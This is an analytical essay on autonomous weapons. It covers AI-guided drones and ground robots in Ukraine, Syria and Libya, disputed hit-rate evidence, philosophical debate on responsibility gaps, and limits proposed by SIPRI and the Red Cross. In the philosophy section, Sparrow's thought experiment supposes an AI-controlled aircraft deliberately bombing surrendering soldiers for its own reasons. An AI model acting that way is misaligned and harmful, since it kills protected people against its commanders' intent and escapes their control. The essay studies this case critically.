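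This may be changing. On 2 December 2026, Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that have an autonomous guidance system. In her brief of 5 December, Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, which would make them autonomous weapon systems. The drones that struck Kyiv did not necessarily choose their own targets, because a drone that compares images to reach a stored location chosen by a person also has autonomous guidance.

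Ukrainian companies have the same ambition. ZIR's developers want a drone that can search a zone and attack what it finds there without any communication. Their software, trained on publicly available data, sorts objects into types that include infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans. Such a drone would have to distinguish a minivan carrying a family from one carrying soldiers, which it could not do from the vehicle type alone.

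### Whether guided drones hit more often

Most published hit rates come from people who use or sell the drones. The Christian Science Monitor published figures that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in July 2024. Developers made claims in a Forbes article, which Euromaidan Press summarised in March 2025 (*Forbes*, 2025). CSIS collected estimates in interviews.

| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Type of figure |
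|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Estimate without guidance, forecast with it |
| Developers, March 2025 | Not given | 80% | Manufacturers' claim |
| CSIS, 2025 | 10–20% overall, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which the same pilots attack similar targets under similar jamming, with and without guidance. The official forecast the figure of 80 per cent before anyone claimed it as a result. Perhaps the forecast was accurate, or perhaps people in a small industry repeated a number they had all heard.

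CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but the ranges it gives imply an improvement of between 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 per cent) and 8 times (from 10 to 80 per cent). For highly skilled pilots, the improvement would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Guidance therefore seems to help beginners most, which fits CSIS's finding that people can learn to use these systems in a day or less. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This adds little evidence, because the hit rates already imply similar numbers. At a 12 per cent hit rate, hitting a target takes about eight drones on average, and at 75 per cent it takes one or two.

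It is also unclear which flights the 80 per cent success rate includes. According to Euromaidan Press, jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. If half of the guided drones were lost before their pilots could mark a target, and 80 per cent of the rest hit, only 40 per cent of all flights would succeed. The 80 per cent figure may therefore apply only to drones that have locked on. Alternatively, most losses may occur in the last few hundred metres, where guidance helps, in which case 80 per cent of all flights could succeed.

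Soldiers' accounts of AI guidance conflict. The commander of a National Guard drone unit reported mixed results from field tests, and the headline on Euromaidan Press's summary said human pilots were still better. But a pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said his team could not have hit it without guidance. By July 2026, Axe thought guidance had largely solved the jamming problem.

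Guidance very probably helps a good deal against jamming, since units that can see their own results have adopted it quickly. How much it helps is much less certain, and losses have continued. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) states that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month to jamming and other causes. This figure cannot cover all FPV drones if jamming really brings down half of them, because Ukraine was buying well over 100,000 drones a month by then, and half of that would be more than 50,000.

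VGI-9 reliably steers a drone into a tank but cannot guarantee that the drone will hit a weak spot, so a hit is not always a success. In an interview that DroneXL quotes, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes. None of the hit rates measures how often the marked object was the wrong one.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Ground robots face harder conditions than drones because they have to get past obstacles, and buildings and hills come between them and their operators. Russia's Uran-9 is a 12-ton tracked vehicle, as big as a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun and missiles. Its designers intended an operator to control it from up to 3 kilometres away.

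Russia tested it in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg that it could not carry out its tasks. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* report his findings:

- Among low buildings, operators could control it only from 300 to 500 metres away.
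- They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- Its sensors identified targets no more than 2 kilometres away, and one optical system often produced false signals from objects on the ground and in the air.
- The cannon fired late six times and failed once. It could fire only when the vehicle was standing still.
- Its rollers and springs kept wearing out, so it needed frequent repairs.

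The Uran-9's broken springs and unsteady gun would have caused trouble anywhere, but the loss of control depended on the surroundings. Bendett points out that an official video showed the vehicle driving around a large field with a few obstacles. In the video, the cannon fired only while the vehicle stood still, so a careful viewer could have spotted the problem with the gun. But a video filmed in an open field could not have shown how the radio would perform between houses.

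The links could have been lost without any jamming. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* notes that hills and buildings alone can interrupt a ground robot's signal. It adds that at such short distances, the enemy can probably fire on the control vehicle. An operator 400 metres from the fighting is hardly safer than a tank crew, although a large part of the robot's purpose was to keep soldiers out of danger.

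Anisimov predicted that robots like the Uran-9 would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he recommended using them once, preferably from a stationary position, against fixed positions, and always alongside other troops with repair crews close by. Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019. In *From Hype to Humiliation*, an article for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, Kohanets reports no verified use of it in combat in Ukraine.

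### A machine gun at the crossroads

In December 2025, the Ukrainian army's news service, ArmyInform, announced in *Our terminator* (2025) that a ground robot had held a position for 45 days in place of infantry. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, is a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. The army said the robot had stopped every Russian attempt to break through and that no Ukrainian soldier had died.

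People drove the robot and fired its gun by remote control. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that the operator was about 10 kilometres away. Drones watched the area continuously and sent back what they detected. Once someone confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and opened fire. The manufacturer, DevDroid, says the robot can also plot its own course, but Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought* says it is unclear how autonomous the robot is.

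The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Business Insider that "only the UGV [unmanned ground vehicle] system was present at the position". But every two days the vehicle went to a crew about 4 kilometres behind the line, who serviced the gun, loaded ammunition and recharged the battery. This took four hours, or about 8 per cent of the time. The soldiers then bought extra batteries with their own money, which reduced the time to two hours.

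Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* gives a different account, also from the commander, in which the robot drove to a crossroads each day and withdrew to cover each evening. If that is right, it was away from its post for much of the 45 days. Zinkevych also said that it had served at several positions, whenever a local command post asked for it.

The accounts also give different dates for the mission. Washington Technology dates it to the summer of 2025, and Business Insider to December. Zinkevych's company was set up in September, and the army published its account on 24 December, so a mission by that company most likely took place in the autumn.

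All these accounts come from the unit, its parent corps or the manufacturer, and nobody independent has confirmed the results. The details about batteries are probably reliable, because they make the robot look less impressive. An army official also told Washington Technology that there was never enough battery charge or ammunition, and that planning a mission was much harder for a ground robot than for a drone. The trips to and from the position are also dangerous. A commander near Kupiansk, whose brigade sends supply robots forward every night, told DW that the Russians were hunting them.

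The crew, the operator, the robot and the drones overhead all helped hold the crossroads. Using the robot in place of infantry moved soldiers out of range of most Russian weapons, but the defence still needed them. In a larger operation near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People still operated all of the machines remotely, according to CSIS.

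The Droid was probably no more independent of its operator than the Uran-9, yet it apparently succeeded where the Uran-9 failed. Its job was easier, since it mostly had to watch a known place and fire at anyone who approached. It also had drones to look for targets, an operator far from the fighting and a place to go for repairs. Its role resembled the limited one Anisimov had recommended, though his forecast of 10 to 15 years looks too long for it.

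Ukraine could let robots like the Droid fire by themselves, which would help when the link fails. Kryzhanivska, who first reported the operation, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose this because civilians, including children and old people, still live in the areas where the army fights. The army has not turned these areas into the kind of empty strip that made a sentry gun's task easy.

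### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya

Many people think that an autonomous weapon has already hunted people, and their main evidence is one paragraph in a UN report on Libya. In 2020, forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish help, drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops, and described the drones as unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2".

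The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" ability.

The panel clearly believed that such weapons had taken part, but it did not specify which attacks the Kargu-2 carried out and which ordinary remote-controlled aircraft did, or explain how it knew what mode the Kargu-2 was in. A drone that can attack without a data link may still be under manual control for a whole war, just as customers of the Super aEgis II chose to keep their sentry guns under manual control.

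The lack of a data link doesn't settle the question either, because an FPV drone with terminal guidance also needs none once its pilot has marked a target. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself after launch, which would make it an autonomous weapon system. But the argument depends mostly on this one word, and the panel gave no example of an attack in which the drone did this.

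It is also uncertain whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. According to a news article in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, the panel wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's own text, however, these words directly follow a mention of Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and seem to refer to them. The article also notes that the panel did not explicitly say anyone had died. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, refers only to a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

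The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had an obvious motive to deny it, as Samsung had with its sentry robot. According to the article in the ICRC's casebook, the drone can either be flown manually or steer itself by machine vision. Both accounts could be true, because a drone could steer itself towards a target that a person has chosen.

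The panel also mentions that a Turkish jamming system had disabled Haftar's drones. Since the Tripoli forces were the side doing the jamming, they may have had less reason than the Ukrainians to make their drones work without a link, unless the jammer also interfered with their own drones.

The panel's list of illegal deliveries to Libya includes a better candidate for an autonomous weapon, a Harpy for the Tripoli forces. The panel identified the Harpy in April 2020, several weeks before the Kargu-2. A Harpy undoubtedly selects its own target, though it targets radars rather than people.

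An eyewitness could hardly have settled the question, because a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether a pilot marked the truck or the software selected it. As with the two patrol robots, an investigator would have to examine the program or its settings.

### When the link fails

A robot that takes over its operator's decisions whenever their link fails becomes more independent of other agents. But the conditions that break the link also tend to make the robot's decisions worse.

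According to Kohanets, the Uran-9 has a limited ability to detect, identify and engage enemies without manual direction. If its owners had let it use this ability whenever it lost contact, it would have acted alone in a town for up to an hour and a half, with a sensor that often reported objects that were not targets.

Lost links are indirectly connected to bad decisions, because jamming doesn't blur a robot's camera. Buildings that block radio waves also hide people and vehicles, and soldiers put jammers next to valuable equipment, where they also put camouflage and decoys. A drone that loses satellite navigation may search the wrong area and capture clear images of the wrong things.

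Tests can understate how often targeting software will err in war, because the software may have to choose targets more often in contested sectors, where it also makes more mistakes. Suppose an army makes 500 attacks in quiet sectors and 500 in heavily contested ones, and the software chooses the target whenever the link to the operator fails. If the link fails in 5 per cent of the quiet attacks and 60 per cent of the contested ones, the software makes 25 choices in quiet sectors and 300 in contested ones. If it chooses wrongly 2 per cent of the time in quiet sectors and 20 per cent in contested ones, about 60 of the 325 choices are wrong, or 19 per cent. A test on a quiet range would have shown an error rate of 2 per cent, and a test divided equally between both settings would have shown 11 per cent.

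Human pilots also do worse in these conditions. They are tired and under fire, they often see a poor analogue picture, and CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds. A computer on the drone gets the camera's image directly and without delay. CSIS says recognition software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive people, although it also lists decoys among the things that confuse the software. The software should be compared with a pilot who has a bad connection, and it may sometimes perform better.

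This is a good argument for letting software steer, but a weaker one for letting it choose targets. A pilot who cannot make out what is on the screen can break off the attack. Engineers can program a drone to do the same when its confidence is low, but recognition software often assigns high confidence to wrong identifications of things unlike its training examples, and opponents work hard to present it with such things. Ukrainian developers keep retraining their software on new footage for this reason. A drone that needs no pilot during flight may therefore still depend heavily on people who collect and label images.

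Terminal guidance avoids much of the difficulty because a person chooses the target before the link fails. But if a civilian car pulls up beside the marked truck during the last 36 seconds, nobody may be able to stop the attack. A fibre-optic cable avoids more of the difficulty because the pilot can watch and steer to the end, but it works only as far as the cable reaches.

Neither method is much use for finding a moving target far behind the front when nobody has marked it in advance and no cable or radio link will reach. An army must then either forgo such targets or let the drone choose what to attack. The temptation to let it choose will be strongest where jamming is heaviest, which is also where the drone is likely to meet the most decoys.

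## Who is responsible when autonomy depends on others

Suppose a drone loses its link, picks a target by itself and destroys a bus. The operator did not choose the bus and could not call the drone off. The commander had ordered an attack on tanks, and the programmers knew nothing about the area. Some philosophers argue that as machines become more autonomous, they will cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Whether this gap exists depends largely on whether a machine's autonomy separates its actions from the choices of the people who built, deployed and support it.

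### The argument for a gap

Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this rule breaks down for machines that learn, such as those with neural networks, because nobody can predict their future behaviour. He concluded that makers and operators are therefore neither morally responsible nor liable for that behaviour, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

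Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. It has reasons, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard, or that it wants revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

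1. A war is just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what the machine chose.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible for the deaths that such a machine causes.
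6. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that the least respect an army owes its enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths. He adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for occasional accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

He thinks that anti-personnel mines also violate the first premise, since nobody decides which person a mine kills. But a court could easily convict an officer who laid one beside a school. If justice requires someone to choose each victim, it rules out a lot of artillery fire as well as mines. A requirement only that someone can answer for each death seems more plausible, and it is harder to show that autonomous weapons fail this test.

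On the fourth premise, Sparrow argues that fining a robot, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved us. A robot capable of such suffering would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots.

### The premise that separates machines from people

The second and third premises rely on Sparrow's further claim that when an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions". He compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home.

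The claim is plausible for grown-up children because of what Sparrow means by autonomy. For him, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends. This is close to the philosopher's meaning. The engineer's meaning does not support the claim, since a sentry gun that fires without further instruction still serves an end that people gave it.

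Sparrow grants that existing weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He is writing about future machines that have something like beliefs, desires and values, and revise them as they learn. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a Harpy creates a responsibility gap, even though it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

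Robert Sparrow expects future robots to resemble child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes enough decisions himself that his commander does not fully control him, but he does not understand enough to be responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue instead that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings committed by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. They reason that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, as when a driving instructor hands a learner the car keys and stays at home.

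Simpson and Müller have the stronger argument in this exchange. They admit that children sometimes kill without any adult being responsible, if the parents could not have foreseen it. But somebody always arms a military robot and sends it out, knowing that it may kill.

Matthias's argument has a similar weakness. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) gives the example of firing a gun blindly into the air. The shooter cannot control where each bullet lands, but he is grossly negligent. Likewise, someone who cannot predict exactly what a learning machine will do may be able to predict that it will do something dangerous.

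### Opening the black box

Noorman and Johnson argued in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014) that people use "autonomy" as a metaphor when they talk about robots, and then treat it as a black box whose contents they do not examine. They argue that the questions about responsibility change significantly once we look at how designers and developers understand autonomy and build it.

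Opening the sentry gun's black box would reveal many human decisions. Somebody chose which shapes count as a person, how long the gun waits after its warning and how certain the software must be before it fires. If the makers set the certainty threshold low, the gun will miss fewer raiders but shoot more farmers. An investigator could find out who chose the setting and what they knew about farmers at the time. Opening the box reveals less if the software learned from examples, because nobody wrote the rule it follows. Even so, people selected the examples, tested the result and decided it was good enough to use.

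*Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) treats responsibility as a set of practices. According to *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (Noorman, 2014), continuing negotiations among the people involved determine how far anyone is responsible for a robot's behaviour. They negotiate both what the technology should do and how to assign responsibility for it. On this view, an army can prevent some gaps in responsibility by agreeing in advance that whoever signs the order to install a gun will answer for what it shoots.

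An agreement like this settles who has to answer, but not who deserves blame. A manufacturer and a ministry might agree that neither is liable for a gun that both know to be faulty, or they might make a junior operator solely liable for a gun he cannot stop. To judge whether such an agreement is fair, we have to ask what each person knew and could have done.

### The accountability gap

Dumouchel also thinks that only people can be responsible for what a weapon does. In his view, as weapons become more autonomous, responsibility moves up the chain of command to people whom nobody can bring to court. He calls the result "not a responsibility gap, but an accountability gap".

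Dumouchel's main example is the American drone strikes in countries such as Pakistan. When a strike kills a terrorist commander, the United States government immediately claims responsibility. The other country might have captured and tried a helicopter pilot, but it cannot try a drone. It could instead accuse the president and the most senior generals, but they are beyond its reach. Dumouchel adds that modern communications let senior leaders watch and direct an operation themselves, without relying on subordinates who might disobey.

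The distinction is useful because a person can be responsible even when no one can make him answer for it. But the drones in the example have crews, whom an American court could try. The gap exists between a powerful country and a weaker one, and a cruise missile with no autonomy in choosing its target would create the same gap. Dumouchel partly accepts this, writing that how a country assigns responsibility for its drone strikes has little to do with whether the drones are fully autonomous.

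He also admits that even within a drone crew it can be hard to determine who is responsible, because the pilot and the sensor operator carry out a strike together. He cites Dewyn, who sees no such difficulty because the control station records everything. A recording helps investigators only if the government that owns it lets them see it.

### Many hands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. One reason is the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm and perhaps none of them knew or controlled enough to bear responsibility for all of it.

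Small mistakes by different people can combine, as they did in the loss of a British Tornado in 2003. Different people dealt with the aircraft's equipment, the Patriot battery's codes and the computer's criteria for recognising missiles. The systems that support a modern drone involve far more people, so there are more opportunities for this to happen.

Many people contribute to what an autonomous robot does, but not all of them are responsible for it. Dumouchel thinks that people who despair of assigning responsibility in complex systems have confused it with causation. He compares autonomous weapons to pollution, which many people help cause but few are responsible for. A technician who charges a sentry gun's battery helps cause every shot it fires, but he cannot know who will walk past.

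A person normally deserves blame for a contribution only if they could have recognised the danger and done something about it. A commander who never reads the manual does not know the gun's limits, but her ignorance alone does not excuse her, because she could have known them.

In the 2012 article *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Hellström points out that one person's responsibility does not necessarily reduce another's. An officer who gives an order remains responsible for its consequences, and the soldier who carries it out may be responsible too.

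In the remaining cases, everyone did a reasonable job but the parts worked together badly. An army can make these cases rarer by giving one person the job of checking that the parts work together, for example by confirming that a battery has its codes and its radio before it goes on duty. If nobody had that job before an accident, investigators can ask who should have created it.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

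Simpson and Müller accept that machines will sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame, but they deny that this makes the machines impermissible. Their first example is a bridge, for which regulators set the conditions it must withstand, such as a range of temperatures and vehicles of up to 5 tons. Simpson and Müller call the reliability required of the bridge its tolerance level.

If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and the inspector probably is too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

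Some products can be judged reliable enough only by how often they fail overall. In another of Simpson and Müller's examples, a malaria drug is acceptable if it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. The manufacturer is responsible for the harm to that patient and may owe him compensation, but it is not to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore replace the responsibility gap with a narrower "blameworthiness" gap. If the government sets a proper standard, the engineers meet it, and the soldiers keep to the stated conditions of use, a robot may still kill some civilians without anyone being at fault.

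They set two conditions for using such robots. When an army includes robots, civilians' risk of unjust death must be lower than it would be if the army consisted only of people, and as low as the technology allows.

The distribution of the risk matters too. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which each person has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 people will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, which reduces the expected deaths to 20. A second reduces them to 11 by raising the risk for one million people to one in 100,000, five times what it was. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy because it sacrifices some people's safety for the sake of others. Robots that meet the two conditions do not have this fault, because they remove the risk to one side's soldiers and also reduce the risk to the other side's civilians.

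That conclusion assumes that the army fights as often as before. Suppose robots halve the risk to civilians in each operation, but the army carries out three times as many operations because it no longer loses soldiers. The total risk to civilians then rises by half. Simpson and Müller say the worry that robots make war too easy is serious, and they do not claim that their two conditions are enough to justify using robots.

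The value of r₂ also depends on where the robot will be used, so a licence based on tests of a sentry gun on an empty strip shows nothing about using the gun in a street.

### Autonomous power and who gets the blame

Hellström instead asks when people will start to blame robots. He observes that a landmine is fully autonomous by many definitions, because nobody directs it, but it can do only one thing in response to one trigger. He therefore introduces the term "autonomous power" for how much a machine can do, respond to and decide on its own. A landmine has very little, the Phalanx has more, and a robot that could obey an order like "Secure that hill" would have a great deal.

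He proposes that people assign more moral responsibility to a robot as its autonomous power increases. Some evidence supports this. In a 1995 study, 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 experiment with a delivery robot, people blamed the robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked for confirmation. They also seemed to blame it less if it explained its behaviour.

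Hellström says this tendency may not be justified, and that designers could use such findings to control it. A tendency to blame the robot could mislead an investigation. A sentry gun has the same autonomous power wherever it stands, so if someone moves it to a worse place, that power cannot explain why it starts to kill the wrong people. But the more sophisticated the gun is, the easier it is for the person who moved it to say the gun made a mistake.

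Hellström replies to Sparrow that if a robot learns from praise and blame, it may make sense to punish it. This seems to confuse punishment with training. A dog learns from a scolding, but when it bites a child, we expect the owner to answer for it. Hellström also suggests that society could accept responsibility collectively, as it does for deaths that result from the speed limits it chooses. But most people endangered by traffic also benefit from roads, while villagers near a foreign army's robots may get nothing in return for the risk.

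### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood argues that responsibility can be clear even when nobody can supervise a weapon after launch. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided, within limits that the user understands. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and launches a weapon that does this. He meant to destroy each vehicle it hits, although he did not pick it out himself.

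Suppose the weapon cannot reliably tell a tank from a bulldozer. The soldier knows this and launches it at night, when he expects no bulldozers to be out, but it hits one anyway. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. Neither wanted to hurt a civilian, but both knew of the risk and took it, so the choice was theirs. Wood requires users to be competent, because someone who does not know that the weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers cannot use it to extend his will in this way.

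A "will-offloading" system, by contrast, leads people to hand their decisions over to it. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to an officer, who comes to approve whatever it suggests. The officer has final approval over every strike but may decide less than a soldier who launches a weapon he cannot recall. Wood does not think all such software has this effect, which also depends on design and training. One could apply the same point to weapons, since the missile that extends a careful soldier's will could let a lazy one avoid thinking about what is in the grid square.

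His argument does not cover everything that worried Matthias, because he assumes the weapon does not keep learning after launch. He thinks armies probably should not use weapons that keep learning. He also assumes that users act in good faith.

### Measuring the operator's share

An operator who approves everything the software suggests contributes little to the result. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure that contribution. They measure causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on outcomes, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility.

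Let Z be the outcome, which is that the gun either fires or does not, and let Y be the software's verdict, "threat" or "no threat". For a weapon like this, the person's share of responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

As before, H stands for uncertainty in bits. The model attributes all of H(Z | Y), the uncertainty that remains after the software's verdict, to the operator. Her share is 0 if she always follows the software, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to the verdict.

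Suppose half of the objects a sentry gun detects are people and half are animals. The software labels the people as threats and the animals as harmless, and the operator never fires at the animals. She approves nine out of ten alarms when the gun is on an empty border strip, but only one in ten when it is near a village.

| Place | H(Z) | H(Z \| Y) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty strip | 0.993 bits | 0.234 bits | 24% |
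| Near the village | 0.286 bits | 0.234 bits | 82% |

The software is the same on the strip and near the village, and its output leaves the same uncertainty. The operator bears more of the responsibility on the strip because an alarm there nearly always leads to a shot, whereas what follows an alarm near the village is much harder to predict.

In their own calculations, Douer and Meyer assume that the operator and the software examine separate evidence, and that the operator combines the two rationally. The results depend on how common real targets are and how well the operator and the software can each tell them from other objects. If both do this equally well, the operator's share of the responsibility is between 40 and 80 per cent in their example. If the software becomes more than twice as good as the operator, her share falls below 20 per cent. Fog could cause this by obscuring her video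 while the gun's heat sensor still worked, even though she would still have the final say over every shot. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading.

The measure gives odd results as a guide to blame. An operator who decides each shot by tossing a coin has a share of 100 per cent, while one who examines every alarm carefully and always agrees with the software has a share of 0. If the operator near the village kept approving nine alarms in ten out of habit, her share would stay at 24 per cent. That low figure would reflect her negligence, so it could hardly excuse it. The share is also an average over many events, so it cannot show who caused a particular death.

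### The sentry gun that somebody moved

Suppose an army owns a sentry gun that fires at anyone who does not respond to its spoken warning. Its software can tell people from animals but not soldiers from civilians. The designer states this limitation in the manual, and an officer approves the gun for an empty border strip closed to civilians. Months later, a commander short of soldiers has it moved to the edge of a village. One night a farmer who is hard of hearing walks home past the gun, and it kills her. An operator was watching and had ten seconds to stop it.

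| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The software cannot recognise civilians | Could have added a lock that disarms the gun outside the approved area |
| Approving officer | The gun is safe only where civilians do not go | Could have insisted on the lock and made sure that commanders knew the limit |
| Commander | People live in the village | Could have left the gun where it was, or required approval for each shot |
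| Operator | Villagers might walk past | Could have objected to the move, or stopped the gun within ten seconds |

The commander is the most to blame. Simpson and Müller hold that soldiers who use a robot outside its set conditions are blameworthy for the people it then kills. The commander resembles the driver who took a 7-ton truck onto the bridge. He made the important change, which was in the gun's surroundings. The gun's autonomy does not break the link between his choice and the farmer's death, because the gun did what it would have done on the strip, and anyone who understood the software could have predicted it.

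The ResQu model would not capture this, because its formula compares only the operator with the software. The commander's decision would appear only as a different environment.

The designer gave an honest warning, but she could have foreseen that someone would move this gun, because soldiers often move equipment. Whether she should have added a lock is less clear. If the lock relied on satellite signals, an enemy could disarm every gun on the border by jamming the signals. She might reasonably have left that decision to the army, as long as she told the army it had to be made.

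If the limit stayed in a file and the commander heard only that the gun was "approved", the approving officer deserves much more of the blame. The commander still deserves some, because a village next to a gun that fires by itself is reason enough to ask whether the approval had limits.

How much the operator is to blame depends on what he could do in those ten seconds. He should have stopped the gun if he was watching one screen and could see an unarmed woman, but he probably had no real chance if he was watching twelve screens in the dark. Sparrow's worry about punishing people for things they did not control fits the operator with twelve screens better than the commander. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

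The commander would be responsible for moving the gun to the village even if it had learned its own rules. Suppose that on the strip it had learned to treat anyone carrying a long object as a raider, and that it shot the farmer because she was carrying a rake. Nobody had predicted this rule, but it is enough that the commander could have predicted that a gun trained on an empty strip would make mistakes in a village.

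The case is harder if nobody moves the gun. Suppose fighting elsewhere drives several families from their homes, they camp on the strip overnight, and the gun kills one person. The gun is still where the officer approved it, but the strip is no longer empty. If refugees had been heading for the border for weeks, the commander should have expected them and switched the gun to manual. If a patrol had checked the strip that evening and nobody had reason to expect refugees, their arrival was more like the flood that comes once in 300 years. The army might then owe the victim's family compensation even though nobody was at fault.

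## Controlling autonomous weapons by limiting where and how they operate

The commander moved the sentry gun to the village without changing the gun or its software. A rule against putting such guns near houses, or a rule requiring a person to approve every shot, could have saved the farmer. If the harm a weapon does depends on its surroundings and users as well as its design, governments can try to control that harm by regulating the weapon, where it operates or the role of the people in charge of it.

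### Three kinds of limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and three colleagues from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out three kinds of limits. Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, for how long and over what area. Limits on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out with fences, warnings and exclusion zones. The third kind concerns the human role and requires people to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it.

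| What the limit restricts | Examples | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | It attacks only radars, searches for 20 minutes, then shuts down | New software, a faulty clock, a false position signal |
| The environment | A fence, warning signs, a closed area of sea | A hole in the fence, refugees, a decision to move the weapon |
| The human role | A person approves each shot, or watches and can stop the weapon | Jamming, tiredness, too many screens |

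One kind of limit often relies on another. For example, the Brimstone missile's search area limits the weapon, but it protects civilians only if the operator has judged the environment correctly.

Fences, software and operators tend to fail for different reasons, so an army benefits from combining them. But an enemy can defeat more than one at once. For example, jamming may cut the operator's link while false satellite signals shift the weapon's estimate of its position by 5 kilometres, so it searches an area that far from the one its users approved.

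Some simple arithmetic shows why area and duration matter. If civilian vehicles turn up at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour, a weapon that searches an area A for a time T will come across about

N = r × A × T

of them. Let r be 0.2. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour meets one civilian vehicle on average. If it searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours, which is how long a Harpy NG can stay in the air, it meets 180. If it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, the short search leads to 0.01 wrong attacks on average and the long one to 1.8. Limiting the weapon to one attack per flight would also limit it to one mistake, though that mistake might still be a bus full of people.

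### What the Red Cross wants to rule out

In its 2021 position, the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

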